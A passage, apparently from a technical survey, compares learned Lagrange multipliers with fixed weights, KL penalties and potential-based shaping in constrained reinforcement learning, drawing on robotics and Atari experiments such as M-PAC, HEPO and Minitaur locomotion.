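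Preserving the best policy doesn't guarantee faster learning. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the potential were the true value of each state under the best policy, an agent could act perfectly by looking one step ahead, but a standard algorithm would still explore to learn the distant consequences of its actions. Their method therefore also starts with a lower discount factor and raises it as the agent gains experience. This speeds up learning if the potential estimates the true values well, but biases the early policies if it doesn't.

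Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial action-value estimates include the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. In these algorithms, a potential is therefore a first guess that later experience can correct. A multiplier, by contrast, keeps affecting the policy however much experience the agent gains, as long as the policy would exceed the limit without it.

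A designer can use constraints and a shaped reward together. Adding a potential-based term to the task reward of a constrained problem does not change which policies are feasible or how they rank, so it can help the agent find the constrained optimum. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also applies a potential to the constraint. The state includes a running tally of the constrained quantity, and the reshaped reward uses the change in the tally's potential at each step.

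This potential is a Huber function, which grows quadratically near zero and linearly further out. Its intermediate values still cancel when the shaping rewards are summed, but the potential has no upper bound, so an agent that keeps exceeding its limit loses reward at a steady rate. Potential-based shaping can therefore change the best policy when the potential is unbounded. An earlier method keeps a similar tally but sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent breaks the limit. That method suits a designer who wants almost every individual run to comply, while the potential controls the long-run average and keeps each reward bounded.

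### Why KL costs leave no ties

M-PAC's main costs are divergences, and for these the equivalence between weights and limits is nearly complete. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exponential formula in the earlier worked example, which gives exactly one best policy for each weight. As the weight falls from a very large value towards zero, the divergence rises continuously from zero to its maximum, so every limit in between has its own weight. Trying enough weights would therefore find every policy that a KL limit can produce. Setting a limit directly avoids that search, and the limit stays correct when the scale of the rewards changes.

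Even a small KL penalty breaks the tie in the 30% example. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between the two actions and the penalty has a coefficient of 0.1. A weight of 1.085 on the costly action then makes the agent take it 30% of the time. But a weight of 1 gives 50% and a weight of 1.2 gives 12%, so the designer would have to set the weight precisely.

A single weight can still fail to suit every situation. Yang and colleagues study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements while penalising divergence from a reference model. Suppose the reference model picks the worse of two responses 90% of the time, the better response has a reward that is higher by 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The optimal policy then still picks the worse response 77% of the time. It favours the better response only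 if the weight falls below 0.46, but lowering the weight would also let the model diverge further from the reference on every other prompt. Yang and colleagues instead add explicit constraints that favour the response people preferred.

### A KL penalty as a reward and an entropy bonus

The reason a KL cost has no ties becomes clear when the penalty is split into two parts:

− λ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = λ Σ π(a|s) log π_ref(a|s) + λ H(π)

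The first part is the average of λ log π_ref(a|s), which is an ordinary reward because it depends only on the state and the action. The second part is an entropy bonus, which cannot be written as a reward on states and actions because it depends on the policy's own probabilities.

With the first part alone, the agent would again pick the better action either always or never. The earlier reference policy picks the better of two actions with probability 0.2. With rewards of 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the better action scores 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61 and the other scores log 0.8 = −0.22, so the agent never picks the better action. If λ is below 0.72, it always picks the better action. With the entropy bonus included, it picks the better action 40% of the time at λ = 1.

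Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, use this split to explain what a KL penalty does when engineers adapt a trained policy to a new requirement. Suppose the reference policy is the best one for some original reward r with an entropy bonus of weight α. Its action probabilities then satisfy

α log π_ref(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

V is the policy's value including future entropy, and the average is over the next state. The last two terms together form a potential-based shaping term, which does not change the optimal policy. Rewarding the agent with α log π_ref therefore amounts to rewarding it with r, even if r is unknown. If the penalty's weight also equals α, the KL penalty makes the agent maximise the original reward plus the new one, with the same entropy bonus as before. On this view, the penalty keeps the agent near its old behaviour and also recovers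 the objective behind that behaviour.

Real reference policies are seldom exactly optimal, and their α may be unknown, so Wang and colleagues give the two parts separate weights. They tested this on three simulated robots, each with an extra requirement. The half-cheetah had to keep one joint from bending, as if its motor had broken. The one-legged hopper earned more reward for height, and the four-legged ant earned more for moving sideways. The table shows the sum of the original and new rewards, averaged over the best policies from five training runs.

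| Robot | Reference policy | KL penalty | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 |

Separate weights did better than the KL penalty on all three robots, but only slightly on the half-cheetah, and the ant's results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 850 and 1,100. On the hopper, leaving the reference policy unchanged would have been better than either method. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the theory's assumptions and the trained policies. Separate weights also give the designer another number to tune.

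M-PAC can already weight imitation and entropy separately to some extent. Its cloning limit applies the same multiplier to both, and its entropy limit adds a second multiplier to entropy alone, so the weight on entropy can exceed the weight on imitation but never fall below it.

### Several reference policies act as one

The same algebra combines several KL penalties into one. Let Λ be the sum of the multipliers λ_k on the divergences from reference policies ρ_k. Then

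Σ λ_k KL(π ‖ ρ_k) = Λ KL(π ‖ ρ̄) − Λ log Z(s)

The combined reference policy ρ̄ is the weighted geometric mean of the separate reference policies. Its probability for each action is the product of their probabilities for that action, each raised to the power λ_k/Λ, divided by Z(s) so that the probabilities of all actions add up to 1.

Suppose the cloned policy picks the first of two actions with probability 0.2, and the uniform policy behind the entropy limit picks it with probability 0.5. With equal multipliers, the geometric means for the two actions are √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.316 and √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.632. Dividing by their sum gives 1/3 and 2/3. The two penalties therefore have the same effect as one penalty, with twice the weight, that pulls the agent towards picking the first action a third of the time.

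Combining demonstrators in this way can make a bad outcome more likely than it is for any one of them. One demonstrator might pass a tree on the left 98% of the time and another on the right 98% of the time, with each taking the other side 1% of the time and hitting the tree 1% of the time. The geometric mean of their policies hits the tree almost 5% of the time, because each demonstrator's low probability of taking the other's route reduces the weight of both routes relative to the tree. Reversing the order of the KL divergence would give the ordinary average, which keeps the collision rate at 1%.

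The remaining term, −Λ log Z(s), depends only on the state. It is zero where the reference policies agree and grows as they diverge, from 0.05Λ in the first example to 1.57Λ at the tree. It has no effect in M-PAC's loss, but if the divergences are part of the return, it penalizes visiting states where the reference policies disagree.

With separate limits, the combined reference policy depends on which limit the agent reaches. Suppose there are two actions, the cloned policy picks the first 20% of the time, and the agent may diverge by at most 0.1 from each of the cloned and uniform policies. If the first action is the rewarding one, the agent picks it with probability 0.395. Only the cloning limit binds, so the entropy multiplier is zero and the combined reference policy is the clone. If the second action is the rewarding one, the agent picks the first with probability 0.28. Only the entropy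 limit binds, so the combined reference policy is uniform. Equal fixed weights would pull the agent towards picking the first action with probability 1/3 in both cases.

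## Do constraints beat fixed weights and shaped rewards in experiments?

When the cost is a divergence, the best policy under a limit on that cost is also the best policy under some fixed weight. So if constraints do better in experiments, it must be because training finds a suitable weight without a search, or because changing the weight during training helps the agent learn. A fair test gives two agents the same preferences and varies only the method of setting the weights. M-PAC's experiments don't include such a test, but some other studies come closer to one.

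### M-PAC on a pendulum

M-PAC adds its limits to A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard policy gradient algorithm. The first test was Pendulum, a simulated task in which the agent applies torque to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better. Durugkar and colleagues first trained an ordinary A2C agent to an average score of −195 and recorded 10,000 demonstrations from it. They used these for both the cloned policy and the GAIL classifier. Every result is an average over ten runs with different random seeds.

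With the demonstrations, M-PAC reached good behaviour faster than A2C. Cloning helped most at the start, while GAIL gave a less direct signal because its classifier was still learning. The speed-up is unsurprising, since these agents could copy a trained A2C agent and the comparison doesn't count the time spent training it.

The multipliers on cloning and slow change rose sharply early in training, to values that held both costs near their thresholds. The GAIL multiplier overtook the cloning multiplier only later, and Durugkar and colleagues say the agent relied heavily on cloning early and on GAIL later. But GAIL is also imitation, so the agent did not move away from its demonstrations as it improved, even though they had given that kind of shift as a reason for learning the weights.

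Agents without demonstrations also learned faster than A2C, whether they had the entropy limit, the limit on change, or both. The entropy result is odd because the entropy multiplier stayed at zero when M-PAC used all four preferences. M-PAC replaces A2C's entropy bonus with the entropy limit, so if the multiplier also stayed at zero when entropy was the only limit, those agents were A2C agents without the bonus. Their advantage would then show that a bonus with a weight of 0.1 was too large for Pendulum, and a smaller fixed weight might have worked as well as the limit.

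| Setting | Pendulum | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 2 | 1.5 |
| Threshold on change | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Cloning and GAIL thresholds | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step size of the multipliers | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of A2C's entropy bonus | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Parallel copies of the task | 8 | 16 |
| Steps in each copy | 100,000 | 625,000 |

The appendix labels the first column of settings "Acrobot", but the paper has no Acrobot experiment, so the settings are presumably for Pendulum. Pendulum's torque ranges from −2 to 2, and a threshold of 2 allows a policy as concentrated as a uniform choice from an interval 0.54 wide. This limit is loose, which may be why the multiplier never moved. The list also omits η, the rate at which the lagging copy follows the policy, so readers can't tell how fast a threshold of 0.03 lets the policy change.

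### Seven Atari games

For *Ms. Pac-Man*, the demonstrations were six episodes from the non-expert play-tester. Over ten runs each, M-PAC learned faster with all four preferences than with only the two that need no demonstrations, so even mediocre human play was useful. The experiment doesn't show whether constraints were a good way to use the human data, because both groups of agents had constraints and only one had the data. On Atari games with human demonstrations, the multipliers occasionally grew so large that they dominated the training signal.

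Durugkar and colleagues then tested M-PAC without demonstrations on seven games, using only the limits on entropy and on change. They roughly swept the settings and trained for 10 million steps, again with ten runs. The PPO scores come from the paper that introduced PPO.

| Game | A2C | PPO | M-PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,686 | 2,097 | 2,495 |
| *Beam Rider* | 3,032 | 1,590 | 3,157 |
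| *Breakout* | 303 | 275 | 327 |
| *Pong* | 19.7 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,714 | 1,205 | 908 |
| *Space Invaders* | 745 | 943 | 600 |
| *Q\*bert* | 5,879 | 14,293 | 3,769 |

M-PAC won three games, roughly tied on *Pong* and lost three. It beat the better of the two baselines by only 4% to 19% in its wins, but fell 36% to 74% short in its losses. On *Q\*bert* it scored about a quarter of PPO's result and also did worse than plain A2C. The table doesn't show the spread between runs, so the 4% win on *Beam Rider* could easily be chance. Durugkar and colleagues call the results preliminary and describe M-PAC as competitive, but that description seems too generous for *Q\*bert*.

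The entropy threshold makes the table harder to interpret. M-PAC defines it as a cap on the policy's divergence from the uniform policy. *Breakout* has four actions, so this divergence can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39, and a cap of 1.5 has no effect. M-PAC would then have won *Breakout* with a limit on policy change but no constraint keeping the policy random. If 1.5 were instead a minimum on the entropy itself, no *Breakout* policy could satisfy it.

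The same threshold is much stricter in games with more actions. If an agent spreads its remaining choices evenly, it can choose one action at most 72% of the time on average in *Seaquest*, which has 18 actions, and about 95% of the time in *Q\*bert*, which has six. The strict threshold might have hurt M-PAC on *Seaquest*, but it can hardly explain the much larger loss on *Q\*bert*.

The paper shows the loss with fixed weights next to its own but reports no experiment with it. Such an experiment would train an agent on the same four costs with constant weights, perhaps including the multipliers' final values from an earlier run. If that agent learned just as fast, the benefit would have come from the preferences themselves. The Pendulum curves show that the multipliers respond to violations as intended, but the rest of the evidence is about M-PAC as a whole.

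### Least effort for a required reward

In the same year as M-PAC, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, compared learned multipliers with both a shaped reward and fixed weights. They wanted to stop simulated robots from switching rapidly between extreme forces, a habit that scores well in simulation but wears out real motors. Their method turns the usual problem around. It limits the task reward from below and minimises the preference cost:

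minimise E[Q_c] subject to E[Q_r] ≥ V_min

Q_c and Q_r are the expected discounted totals of control cost and task reward. In the first tests, the maximum reward was 1 per step, and the designers required 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, V_min is therefore 0.9/(1 − 0.99), or 90.

A beginner can't meet this floor, so the multiplier on it starts high and training first concentrates on the task. A very large multiplier would make the estimated values swing widely, so the algorithm divides by 1 + λ:

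Q = [ λ (Q_r − V_min) − Q_c ] / (1 + λ)

The weights on reward and cost now always add up to 1. A multiplier of 99 gives the reward a weight of 0.99, and a multiplier of 1 splits the weight evenly.

The three benchmark tasks came with a shaped reward that combined success with a bonus for gentle control. Bohez and colleagues compared their method with an agent trained on this reward and with one that ignored control effort. Each cell gives the average reward without the control bonus, then the average control cost.

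| Task | Learned multiplier | Original shaped reward | Effort ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 0.89 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 1.92 |
| Humanoid stands | 0.96 / 5.6 | 0.95 / 27.5 | 0.96 / 37.2 |
| Humanoid walks | 0.87 / 21.6 | 0.96 / 29.6 | 0.95 / 26.8 |

The standing humanoid did equally well with 80% less control effort, partly by keeping its legs closer together. In the cart task, the difference was greatest once the pole was up. In the second half of each episode, the cost was 0.013 with the learned multiplier and 0.074 with the shaped reward.

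Walking is a less clear success, because the agent saved effort by giving up reward. Nothing rewarded it for walking faster than the floor required, and over full episodes it fell slightly short of 0.9. The original reward also included the control bonus differently, and the experiment tested only that version. Retuning the bonus might have closed some of the gap.

The tests on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, address that objection. The simulated robot had to cross rough ground at a required speed while minimizing a penalty, which was its power use plus an extra amount when its legs hit its body. The comparison agents received the same penalty with a fixed weight, and their reward stopped increasing once they reached the required speed. Bohez and colleagues tried four weights, with four runs for each. The table leaves out the largest, which made the robot stand still, and the smallest,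 which made it much too fast. Each cell gives the difference from the required speed in metres per second, then the penalty in watts.

| Required speed | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.0003 | Learned multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 / 104 | +0.07 / 112 | +0.01 / 127 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 / 210 | +0.15 / 207 | +0.03 / 107 |
| 0.3 | +0.06 / 155 | +0.16 / 213 | +0.04 / 90 |
| 0.4 | +0.06 / 196 | +0.11 / 306 | +0.05 / 133 |
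| 0.5 | +0.13 / 251 | +0.13 / 333 | +0.05 / 143 |

From 0.2 m/s upwards, the learned multiplier kept the robot close to the required speed with much less power. At 0.1 m/s, both fixed weights in the table used less power than the learned multiplier. Agents trained with the learned multiplier used less power at 0.3 m/s than at 0.1 m/s, which suggests that chance differences between runs were fairly large.

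Without the cap on the reward, the fixed weights produced the same all-or-nothing behaviour as in the earlier two-action example. The robot stood still at a weight of 0.003, and at 0.001 and below it ran to the end of the course at about 1.25 m/s. A weight between 0.001 and 0.003 might have produced a slow walk, but the search was too coarse to tell, with only four weights spaced about a factor of three apart.

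In a harder version, a single policy took the required speed as an input and had to work for any speed up to 0.5 m/s. The learned multipliers kept it within 0.05 m/s of every speed tested in that range, and no single fixed weight did as well across all of them. At a required speed of 0.6 m/s, which was not used in training, the constrained policy fell 0.04 m/s short and its cost roughly doubled.

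This is stronger evidence for learned multipliers than anything in M-PAC's paper, but the two designs also differ in how they treat brief dips below the required speed. With a capped reward, the agent loses reward on every dip, so it has a reason to run faster as a safety margin. The constraint applies to an average over what follows, so faster running can offset brief dips. Some of the saved power may come from this difference rather than from the adjustable weight.

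### A separate multiplier for each state

A floor on the overall average reward would let Minitaur alternate between stopping and sprinting. Bohez and colleagues therefore required the expected future reward to be at least V_min from every state the robot visits, and gave each state its own multiplier λ(s). Because the states vary continuously, a table can't hold a multiplier for each one, so the network that estimates the values also outputs λ(s). This assumes that similar states need similar multipliers.

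Each limit applies to about the next second of movement rather than a single moment, because a discount factor of 0.99 gives most of the weight to roughly the next 100 steps and Minitaur's policy acts 100 times a second. Some states, such as a pendulum hanging straight down, cannot satisfy a uniform floor, so the designer would have to make the floor depend on the state.

With one multiplier for all states and a required speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot swung between moving too slowly and moving too fast and wasting power during training, but eventually settled. With a multiplier for each state, the speed stayed closer to the requirement throughout training, and the final cost was slightly lower.

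*EigenSafe* (2025), by contrast, describes a method for judging and improving the safety of learned controllers that uses a single multiplier. In theory, the method needs a separate multiplier for every state and action, but in practice the single one grew large enough during training to enforce the safety limit. The two results are compatible, because one multiplier can enforce a limit even if training swings widely on the way there. Those swings matter little when a designer cares only about the finished policy.

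Bohez and colleagues also trained a real Sawyer robot arm to reach a target while keeping the cube in its gripper visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. The arm learned to keep the cube visible before it learned to reach the target. It followed the outline of the obstacles and turned its wrist to keep the cube facing the camera. They didn't compare the method with fixed weights on the real arm, so the test shows only that the method works on hardware.

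### A learned weight on the designer's hints

In robotics, the task reward is often a single 1 for success, which a beginner almost never receives. Designers therefore write a heuristic reward with many terms, such as points for moving a hand closer to a door handle. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a way to use such hints without letting the agent exploit them. The method, which first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, is called HEPO:

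maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the expected task reward, H is the expected heuristic reward, and π_H is a second policy that learns from the heuristic reward alone. The multiplier works as in TGRL, with π_H as the baseline, so the heuristic reward loses weight while the main policy does worse on the task than π_H. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary training.

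The experiments covered 29 simulated tasks, from walking robots to pairs of robot hands, with five runs each. The benchmarks' heuristic rewards were already carefully engineered. A HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a run trained on the heuristic reward alone, which is a modest advantage but a reliable one, since the confidence interval stayed above 50%.

The fixed-weight baseline maximised J + H, and on average it did slightly worse than the heuristic reward alone. Lee and colleagues tuned its weight on three tasks, then used the best value, 1, on all 29. On those three tasks the baseline's results depended strongly on the weight, while HEPO did well across a wide range of weights on the heuristic reward. The comparison is close to fair, since both agents have the same two rewards, but HEPO's main policy also learns from data that the heuristic policy collects. Giving the baseline access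 to the same data would have shown how much the multiplier contributes.

Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, did no better than the task reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover the speed of learning. They also use the heuristic reward as the potential. For a four-legged robot, that reward includes progress at each step. Shaping then rewards the change in progress from one step to the next, which measures acceleration, so a robot that runs steadily earns almost nothing from it. A potential such as distance covered would have made a fairer comparison.

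### Rewards written by non-experts

Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of robotics and machine learning, to each write a heuristic reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. In the short time they had, the students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward, half using HEPO and half using PPO. The researchers then trained policies with both algorithms on all twelve final rewards. A score of 1 equals the result of PPO with the benchmark's expert reward, and the averages leave out the best and worst quarter of runs.

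| Method | Average score | Chance of beating the heuristic reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic reward alone | 0.44 | 50% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO was clearly better on nine of the twelve rewards. A constraint ought to correct some of the students' mistakes. One student weighted the penalty on the arm's actions at 1, while the expert reward used 7.5. Two others got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Cheng and colleagues' method, which combines hints with a gradually rising discount factor, also scored 0.00.

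The comparison with PPO is uneven because PPO received only the students' heuristic rewards, while HEPO also received the true reward for opening the cabinet. PPO might have done somewhat better with the true reward added at a fixed weight, but the table for this test doesn't include that combination. The constraint makes poor heuristic rewards less harmful, but HEPO still benefits from good ones, since its scores had a correlation of 0.9 with those of the heuristic reward alone.

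HEPO adds a second policy, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may take too much memory for large language models, and it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. It also requires choosing a step size for the multiplier. The paper lists 0.01, while the example command in the official code, Improbable AI's *hepo*, uses 0.0001.

### Training a robot on constraints alone

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, removed the task reward. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, which has six telescopic legs on wheels, had to stand up from an arbitrary pose. They defined success as a set of constraints. At the end, each hip joint must be within 0.001 radians of its target and each knee within a millimetre. The robot must not fall, touch the floor with its body, swing a hip faster than 2 radians per second or finish at a tilt. The multipliers act as reward weights, which are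 adjusted automatically during training.

The researchers compared five conventional rewards with constraints only on pose and falling, so that both designs specified roughly the same behavior. The constraints produced a robot that stood up properly, but none of the five rewards did. The policy trained with all the limits also worked on the real robot from all 19 starting poses, nine of which were deliberately difficult.

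Ishihara and colleagues acknowledge that some other reward might have succeeded. Their five rewards were at an important disadvantage because they combined every joint into a single distance from the target pose. The constrained agent had twelve separate pose limits, and training could raise the weight on whichever leg was lagging behind. A reward with twelve terms would have matched the constrained agent more closely, but someone would have had to tune twelve weights, which the method is meant to avoid.

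The learning algorithm mattered as well as the constraints. The limits on the final pose give no signal until the last step, and a version of PPO with learned multipliers failed on the task. A version of soft actor-critic eventually performed about as well as the researchers' own algorithm, but it learned more slowly. The finished policy did not satisfy every limit. With all five kinds of limit in place, the average final tilt fell from several degrees to less than a tenth of a degree, but the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero. The method also suits only tasks with a clear standard of success. Ishihara and colleagues note that "walk as fast as possible" still needs a reward.

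### A case where a fixed penalty did better

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) report the opposite result for another heavy robot in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*. They trained a simulated 60-kilogram quadruped to walk forward without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) at any time during training. They chose each method's settings by grid search and trained each for 500 episodes, with at least ten repetitions. With a fixed penalty on tilting, the robot broke the limit three times in 25,000 steps. Primal-dual training with a learned multiplier let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees, with an estimated 2% chance of a violation per step, or roughly 500 violations in 25,000 steps.

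The likely reason is that a multiplier starting near zero takes time to grow large enough, whereas a well-chosen fixed penalty works from the first step. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong counted every violation during training, including those from random exploration. This is a sensible measure for a robot that learns in the real world, where one fall can break it. In a simulator only the final policy matters, so the same delay might do no harm.

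The fixed penalty had its own cost, because its robot reached only about 0.3 m/s, half the speed of a robot with no penalty.

The researchers' method, ROGER, avoided both problems with a weight that adapts to the current penalty without accumulating past ones. With a single preference, if the estimated penalty is a fraction f of its threshold, the penalty receives a weight of f² and the task reward receives 1 − f². Halfway to the limit, the task reward has three quarters of the weight, and at the limit it has none. Because the weights follow the current tilt, they can change within a single stride. ROGER broke the limit once in 50,000 steps and reached 0.6 m/s. (The paper calls this 50% faster than the fixed penalty, but its figures show it was about twice as fast.) A real robot of the same physical weight then learned to walk in under an hour, in five trials without a fall. The result is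 therefore stronger evidence against slowly learned multipliers than against adjustable weights in general.

ROGER assumes, however, that the best behaviour has penalties close to zero, as is the case for a robot that walks upright. A designer who wants a character to jump up to 10% of the time needs a rule that lets it use the whole allowance, but ROGER would have shifted all the weight to the penalty by the time the character reached 10%.

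### How far the right weight varies between tasks

No method was clearly best across different robots. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that methods with Lagrange multipliers were generally the safest of those it tested. On robot arms, though, they had trouble learning the task, while methods that split the problem into levels learned it and stayed safe.

More recent measurements show that a fixed weight that is tolerable in one task can be far too heavy in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task by using a record of earlier episodes. The researchers tried fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on the safety cost and recorded the largest weight at which the agent still kept more than 75% of the return it earned with no penalty. That weight was 1 in a simple navigation task called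 DarkRoom, 10 in two other environments, and 30 in another two, including one with a simulated ant.

When the agents adjusted the multiplier themselves, it peaked on average at 25% to 46% of the largest usable weight and then declined slowly. The peak came within the first three episodes in most environments, but around the tenth in DarkRoom. The level and timing differed between tasks, which is consistent with the case for learned multipliers. The sweep was still necessary because the researchers used its results to cap the multiplier in each environment.

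## How are thresholds chosen, and what goes wrong in training?

With learned multipliers, the designer no longer has to search for weights but still has to choose thresholds. A threshold is easier to choose when it means something outside training. A game studio can decide that a character may spend 1% of its time in lava, and can check this by watching it play. A KL divergence of 0.1 has no everyday meaning, and a threshold like that can take as much tuning as a weight, as it did for COSIL.

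### Conventions and trial runs

Some thresholds are little more than conventions. M-PAC uses the same thresholds, 0.1 for imitation and 0.03 for policy change, on a pendulum and in Atari games, although the best distance from a demonstrator presumably differs between the two. In the marble game, Papadopoulos and Vouros follow earlier work and set the entropy target at 40% of its maximum, which is 0.88 out of 2.20 for nine possible actions. A threshold chosen by convention does no harm while the constraint is slack, but once the constraint binds, the threshold determines how much reward the agent gives up.

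A designer can use a trial run to help choose thresholds. Roy and colleagues describe robot experiments in which other researchers first trained an agent without limits, measured its typical costs, and then set thresholds based on them. Such a run shows how often an agent breaks a rule when nothing discourages it, but not how rarely it could break it. SHAIL's likelihood floor is less likely to be unattainable, because a supervised learner has already reached it.

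### Thresholds as frequencies

Roy and colleagues avoid the trial run by restricting the form of the costs. Each cost is an indicator, which equals 1 when the agent shows a certain behaviour and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted total of such a cost is

J_k(π) = Z · Pr(behaviour k), where Z = 1 + γ + γ² + …

Pr is the probability that the agent is engaged in the behaviour at a random moment, with earlier moments weighted more heavily. Dividing the limit by Z turns it into a frequency between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, Z is 10 for an endless task, so a limit of 1 on the discounted total allows the behaviour 10% of the time. In practice, their program averages the indicator over recent steps.

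Indicators also make it easy to require the opposite behaviour. "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time", and the new cost is 1 minus the old one. Reversing the cost's sign instead would turn a penalty into a bonus, which the agent might collect by prolonging the episode.

However, an agent can lower a frequency by waiting. If a trip takes 20 steps and 2 of them cross lava, the agent spends 10% of its time in lava. If it first stands on safe ground for 180 steps, the figure drops to 1%, but the crossing is no safer. Discounting the task reward discourages such delays, but a designer who wants the agent to cross less lava should limit the number of lava steps per trip.

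### Learning the limit from demonstrations

Sometimes the designer can't write down the unwanted behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulator with two bridges to a goal. In the real world, a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the simulator leaves it out, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge because it is shorter. A demonstrator who takes the longer route gives up reward for no reason visible in the simulator, and a program can infer from this that the lower bridge is forbidden.

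Anwar and colleagues train an agent under the current costs, then adjust a classifier so that the demonstrator's choices look permitted and the agent's other choices look forbidden, and repeat the two steps. An extra term favours the fewest prohibitions that explain the demonstrations. They want absolute prohibitions, which would mean a threshold of zero. But the classifier's output never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so every policy has some cost and none could meet that threshold. They use a very small positive number instead.

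*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning limits that hold on average. For example, a single trip may use more than 3 units of energy as long as the average over all trips does not exceed 3. The method fixes the threshold in advance and learns only the cost function. Fixing the threshold loses nothing, because a limit of 3 at a cost of 1 per unit is the same as a limit of 30 at a cost of 10 per unit.

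Gaurav and colleagues tested the method on two grid worlds and two versions of cart-pole, with five runs each. The mean squared error between the learned and true costs was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method and 0.12 to 0.31 for a method based on GAIL. But the method must be given the task reward and can learn only one constraint. They also suspect that a careless demonstrator would cause it to learn a constraint under which the careless behaviour was the best possible.

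Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid learning a cost by directly limiting how far the agent diverges from the demonstrations. In their simplest marble game, an agent trained with their method broke the unstated rules 0.087 times per game, while one trained with Anwar and colleagues' method broke them 1.54 times despite having eight times as much training. With the direct method, the designer must still choose a divergence threshold. The method also keeps the agent close to the demonstrator's style, whereas a learned cost can in principle be reused with a different reward or robot.

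### The final multiplier as a price

Once training has settled, a multiplier is the price of its limit in reward, as the earlier two-action example showed for a KL limit. If J* is the best return that the limits allow, then

λ_k = ∂J* / ∂l_k

which is the reward gained per unit of loosening, or lost per unit of tightening. The expert car from the introduction mixes careful and reckless driving, so under a limit of c collisions an hour, with c below 2, it earns 80 + 40c. The multiplier is therefore 40. Tightening the limit from 1 collision to 0.9 costs 4 an hour, and the designer can ask whether a tenth of a collision is worth that much.

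The multiplier usually falls as a limit loosens. In the earlier example of an agent held close to a reference policy, the multiplier is 2 at a KL limit of about 0.02 and only 0.5 at a limit of about 0.47. Allowing another 0.01 of divergence raises reward by 0.02 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. A designer who can't judge what a given divergence means can therefore start with a tight limit and loosen it until the next step adds too little reward to matter. This requires several training runs, or one run with a slowly changing limit, and its accuracy depends on how well the multiplier has converged.

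### Limits that contradict each other

Raising the Lagrange multipliers can't enforce a set of limits that no policy can meet. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, and the reference policy picks the first with probability 0.2. The designer allows a KL divergence of at most 0.03 from the reference policy, which caps the first action's probability at about 0.303. To keep the agent random, the designer also allows a divergence of at most 0.05 from the uniform policy, which requires that probability to be at least 0.343. No policy can meet both limits, even though each looks reasonable alone.

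At least one multiplier is rising whatever the agent does. The policy drifts to a compromise in which it picks the first action about 32.6% of the time and exceeds each limit by roughly 0.013. Both multipliers then grow without end, and the rewards have less and less influence on the policy. At M-PAC's step size of 0.0001, an excess this small takes about 800,000 updates to raise a multiplier by 1, so a short run might end before anyone noticed the problem. If the limits contradict each other by more, the multipliers grow faster and outweigh the rewards sooner.

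Durugkar and colleagues warn that preferences may contradict each other. They occasionally saw runaway multipliers on Atari games, which they attribute to limits that were too tight, though they don't say which ones. Possibly the play-tester's moves were predictable, so imitating them conflicted with the entropy limit.

The obvious remedy is to loosen a limit. In the example, it is enough to raise either the limit on divergence from the uniform policy to 0.08 or the other limit to 0.056. To check whether the limits are too tight, the designer can train an agent without the task reward. If the multipliers still keep rising, the agent can't meet the limits even when meeting them is its only objective.

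Loosening a constraint comes too late if the multipliers have already damaged the network. Roy and colleagues showed this by training an agent under a rule it could not satisfy, never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced the rule with a feasible one for the last 2.5 million. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the errors in the value estimates had exploded and the agent's performance had collapsed.

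They prevent this by passing the multipliers through a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into positive weights adding up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(a₀) + Σ exp(z_j) )

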